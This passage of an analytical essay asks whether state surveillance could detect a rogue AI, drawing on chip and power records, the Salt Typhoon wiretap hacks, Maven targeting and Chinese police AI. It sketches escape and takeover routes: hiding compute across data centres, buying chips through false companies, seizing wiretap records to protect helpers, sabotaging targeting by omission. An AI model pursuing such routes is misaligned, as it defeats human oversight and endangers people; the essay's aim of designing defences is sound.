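Records of computing equipment are more directly relevant to AI, since every AI needs hardware to run on. A rough calculation shows which projects would stand out. It assumes that each advanced chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and that an average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts.

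| Operation | Chips | Power | Homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a very large model | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | about 117,000 |
| Running many copies of a model | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | about 1,200 |
| Running one server | 8 | 11 kilowatts | about 9 |

An electricity company would almost certainly notice the first operation, because it would have to plan the supply in advance. The second would look like any modest data centre. The third would fit in an office, and a server of that size can run some large open-weight models. Investigators could therefore use these records to find a big secret training project, but would be unlikely to find a finished AI that has escaped.

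A rogue AI might not need its own equipment either. If it took 1% of the computing power in each of a hundred data centres, and each centre's electricity use normally varied by 5% from day to day, the theft would be hard to detect from any centre's electricity meter. The companies that rent out the computers would have better evidence, because they can see which customer is using which machines. One useful warning is a sudden request for graphics chips from a customer who has never used them, like the one an intruder made through a victim's cloud account.

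Without the kind of tracking that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, chip records also miss many chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper end of that range would be enough for the largest project in the table.

Even a perfect register would show only where the chips are. If a misaligned AI is running in its developer's own licensed data centre, as in *AI 2027*, every record will look normal. Finding out what the chips are computing requires an inspection or an honest report from the company.

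Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which governments use AI to make society easier to monitor while other people use it to make their affairs harder to follow. AI could help create false identities and complex financial structures that would make it easier to buy chips secretly. Billions of ordinary AI agents would also generate so much activity that a rogue agent's purchases might not stand out.

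Governments may fail to act even when their tools work. Bullock and colleagues cite a field test in which a model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process. A rogue AI that bought chips through invented companies would benefit from the same delay.

### Hackers in the wiretap system

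The best evidence that an intruder can use a state's surveillance tools comes from the hacks by Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese group. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine major American phone and internet providers, including Verizon and AT&T. *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that at several companies, the hackers got into the "lawful intercept" systems that CALEA requires. Those systems hold law enforcement's requests to wiretap suspected criminals and spies.

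The FBI and CISA said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied some information covered by court-ordered requests, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. Those people included Donald Trump and JD Vance.

The wiretap systems may not have been the main target. Officials quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) said the group had spent months breaking into dozens of telecom firms in the United States and elsewhere. As of December 2024, the group had not been completely removed.

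The FBI later had a breach of its own. On 17 February 2026, it began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores data on whom surveillance targets call and who calls them. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the intruders probably saw the targets' phone numbers, which could show a foreign government whom the United States is watching. According to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), the system also contained personal information about people under investigation.

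A rogue AI with this access could find out which of its helpers the FBI had noticed and stop using them. It would gain even more if it could change the records, for instance by removing a helper's number from the list of phones to tap. The official accounts describe copying, so they are strong evidence that an intruder could read such a system but weak evidence that it could control one. The suspected hackers are human, which suggests an AI would not need superhuman ability to do the same.

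Gallagher describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks. CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards that could have prevented the Salt Typhoon hacks. His claim is hard to judge. One of the weaknesses the report identified was an old signalling system called SS7, which former officials told Gallagher the hackers had used for early reconnaissance but not to get in. But secrecy kept outsiders from pressing for repairs.

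Removing a known risk can also take years. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation found three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. It also reports that one carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This doesn't prove that the carrier helped the hackers, since internet traffic passes through many companies' networks.

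### A general model inside a targeting system

A general AI may not have to break into a surveillance system, because people may already have installed it there. Maven, a military platform from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. During the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

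On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. The number of dead is uncertain. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while other accounts put the number of children killed at about 120.

The cause is also in dispute. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's openly partisan newsletter. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of the Bloomberg investigation, identifies the AI as Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).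 The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, nearly nine months after the strike.

Claude's role is even less clear. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

How much protection that gives depends on how long the human has to check each target. At ten minutes per target, 21 officers working eight-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in a day. If each check took three hours, they would need 375 officers. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, which would have left more time for checks, but staff cuts would have left less. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a drone developer from Ukraine describes the danger revealed at Minab as one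 already well known from the use of semi-autonomous weapons.

None of these accounts suggests that an AI deliberately chose a school, but the case matters for takeover risk because a misaligned model in the same position would already have access to secret intelligence and the attention of the officers who order strikes. It could influence them by leaving out one warning. If investigators need most of a year to explain a strike, they might also take that long to distinguish sabotage from an outdated photograph. The developer can't help investigators much if it doesn't know what its model did.

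Supporters of military AI hope it will make strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the American military's early use of AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the military began using AI, but this alone doesn't show that AI was the cause, since the nature of the fighting can change too. Palantir has since begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

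### Does surveillance make governments stronger?

If surveillance strengthens rulers, fewer people will be able to object when a ruler hands power to an AI. The most careful evidence comes from China, where *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with local police purchasing records. Police bought more face-recognition AI in the quarter after protests and other unrest.

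It is harder to tell whether the AI then prevented protests, because police buy most of it where protests are likely. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can keep people at home, and police purchases do not affect the weather. The researchers first estimated how favourable each district's weather was to unrest, and then tested whether good protest weather led to less unrest in places that already had a lot of police AI. With everything measured in standard deviations, their main estimate is

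effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI.

In a district with an average amount of police AI, the weather's effect on unrest is 0.92. In a district one standard deviation above average, it is 0.69, a quarter lower. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect roughly in half, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

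AI bought by parts of local government other than the police made no clear difference. This suggests that police use was responsible, rather than some other trait of the districts that bought AI, such as more competent officials. The researchers do not claim that China's stability comes mainly from AI.

They also found that a year after police departments bought face-recognition AI, the departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new officers worked at desks. This supports Forethought's worry that AI will let rulers manage with fewer helpers.

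The technology also spreads to other countries. Chinese firms that won police contracts after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. In their later study of trade, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. These purchases coincided with a decline in the countries' political institutions but may not have caused it, since a government already becoming more repressive would also want more surveillance.

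Strong democracies in the data made about 18 purchases on average, compared with between eight and nine for autocracies and weak democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China and less from the United States than strong democracies did. The data show no similar decline in elections when established democracies bought from China, so a tool's effect seems to depend on the institutions of the country using it.

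Bullock and colleagues think AGI could make states too strong or too weak. They use a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state, which society cannot restrain, and an absent one, which cannot keep order or protect rights.

Cheap monitoring makes despotism more likely, partly because it allows perfect enforcement. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook small violations. For example, human drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction. When Tesla's self-driving software did the same, regulators could see every case, and Tesla had to recall the software in 2022. The same monitoring would make it easy to prosecute only opponents, as in Forethought's tax-office example.

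A state becomes too weak if individuals and private groups adopt powerful AI faster than it does. They could then hide from regulators, manipulate elections or organise an insurrection. Such a state might be unable to find or shut down a rogue AI.

A rogue AI in a despotic state would need to control or deceive only a few people to gain a great deal of power. If the state were absent, the AI would face little organised resistance but would have no existing state machinery to seize. Tighter surveillance might protect a weak state from a rogue AI but make a despotic state easier for it to take over.

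### One system or several?

A single surveillance system is easier to coordinate than several. If one agency holds the payment, phone and chip records, it can compare them in minutes, whereas three agencies may spend weeks asking one another for permission. But an intruder who captures that agency's system gets all three sets of records.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of capturing any one surveillance system. A joined system has a 70% chance of detecting the AI's activities if it remains secure. Four separate systems each have a 20% chance of detecting them, or 25% if they share warnings. Capture and detection are independent across systems unless the systems use the same software.

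| Arrangement | AI detected | AI captures everything | AI captures at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joined system | 63% | 10% | 10% |
| Four separate systems | 55% | 0.01% | 34% |
| Four that share warnings | 64% | 0.01% | 34% |
| Four that share warnings but use the same software | 62% | 10% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they show what divided control needs to work. Separating the systems reduces detection somewhat, but a modest amount of sharing can restore it. Separation also makes losing all of them much less likely, though it more than triples the chance of losing at least one. Even a partial loss can be serious, since one phone company's wiretap list might be enough to warn an AI that investigators are close.

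In the last row, the AI needs only one flaw to enter all four systems. This case is worth taking seriously because the Salt Typhoon hackers breached at least nine American phone companies, even though these are separate businesses with their own networks. The risk is similar if cities in many countries depend on one manufacturer for their cameras and updates, because an AI that captured the manufacturer might not have to attack each city separately.

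General models could make this problem worse. Bullock and colleagues warn that if many agencies rely on the same underlying model, it could make harmful decisions at scale, and oversight designed for individual offices might not keep up. The agencies would then share a single point of failure, even if each had its own director.

Bullock and colleagues think centralising control may be the most important way government AI could harm people. They expect that if people can control AGI, a very small number of them will end up making the decisions unless governments deliberately design ways to divide that control.

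Agencies can share warnings without sharing all their data. An investigator could give a bank 50 names and ask whether any of those people had received an unexplained payment. The bank would answer only yes or no, and no agency would need a copy of everyone's accounts. An intruder could still ask the same kind of question, so the bank would have to limit the number of requests and check who was making them.

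Chip and electricity records are a good place to start, partly because they would be of little use to a tyrant. If inspectors find an unexplained data centre, they can ask a court for information about its owners. An AI that took control of the chip register could hide a data centre or find others, but it would not learn which engineers were in debt.
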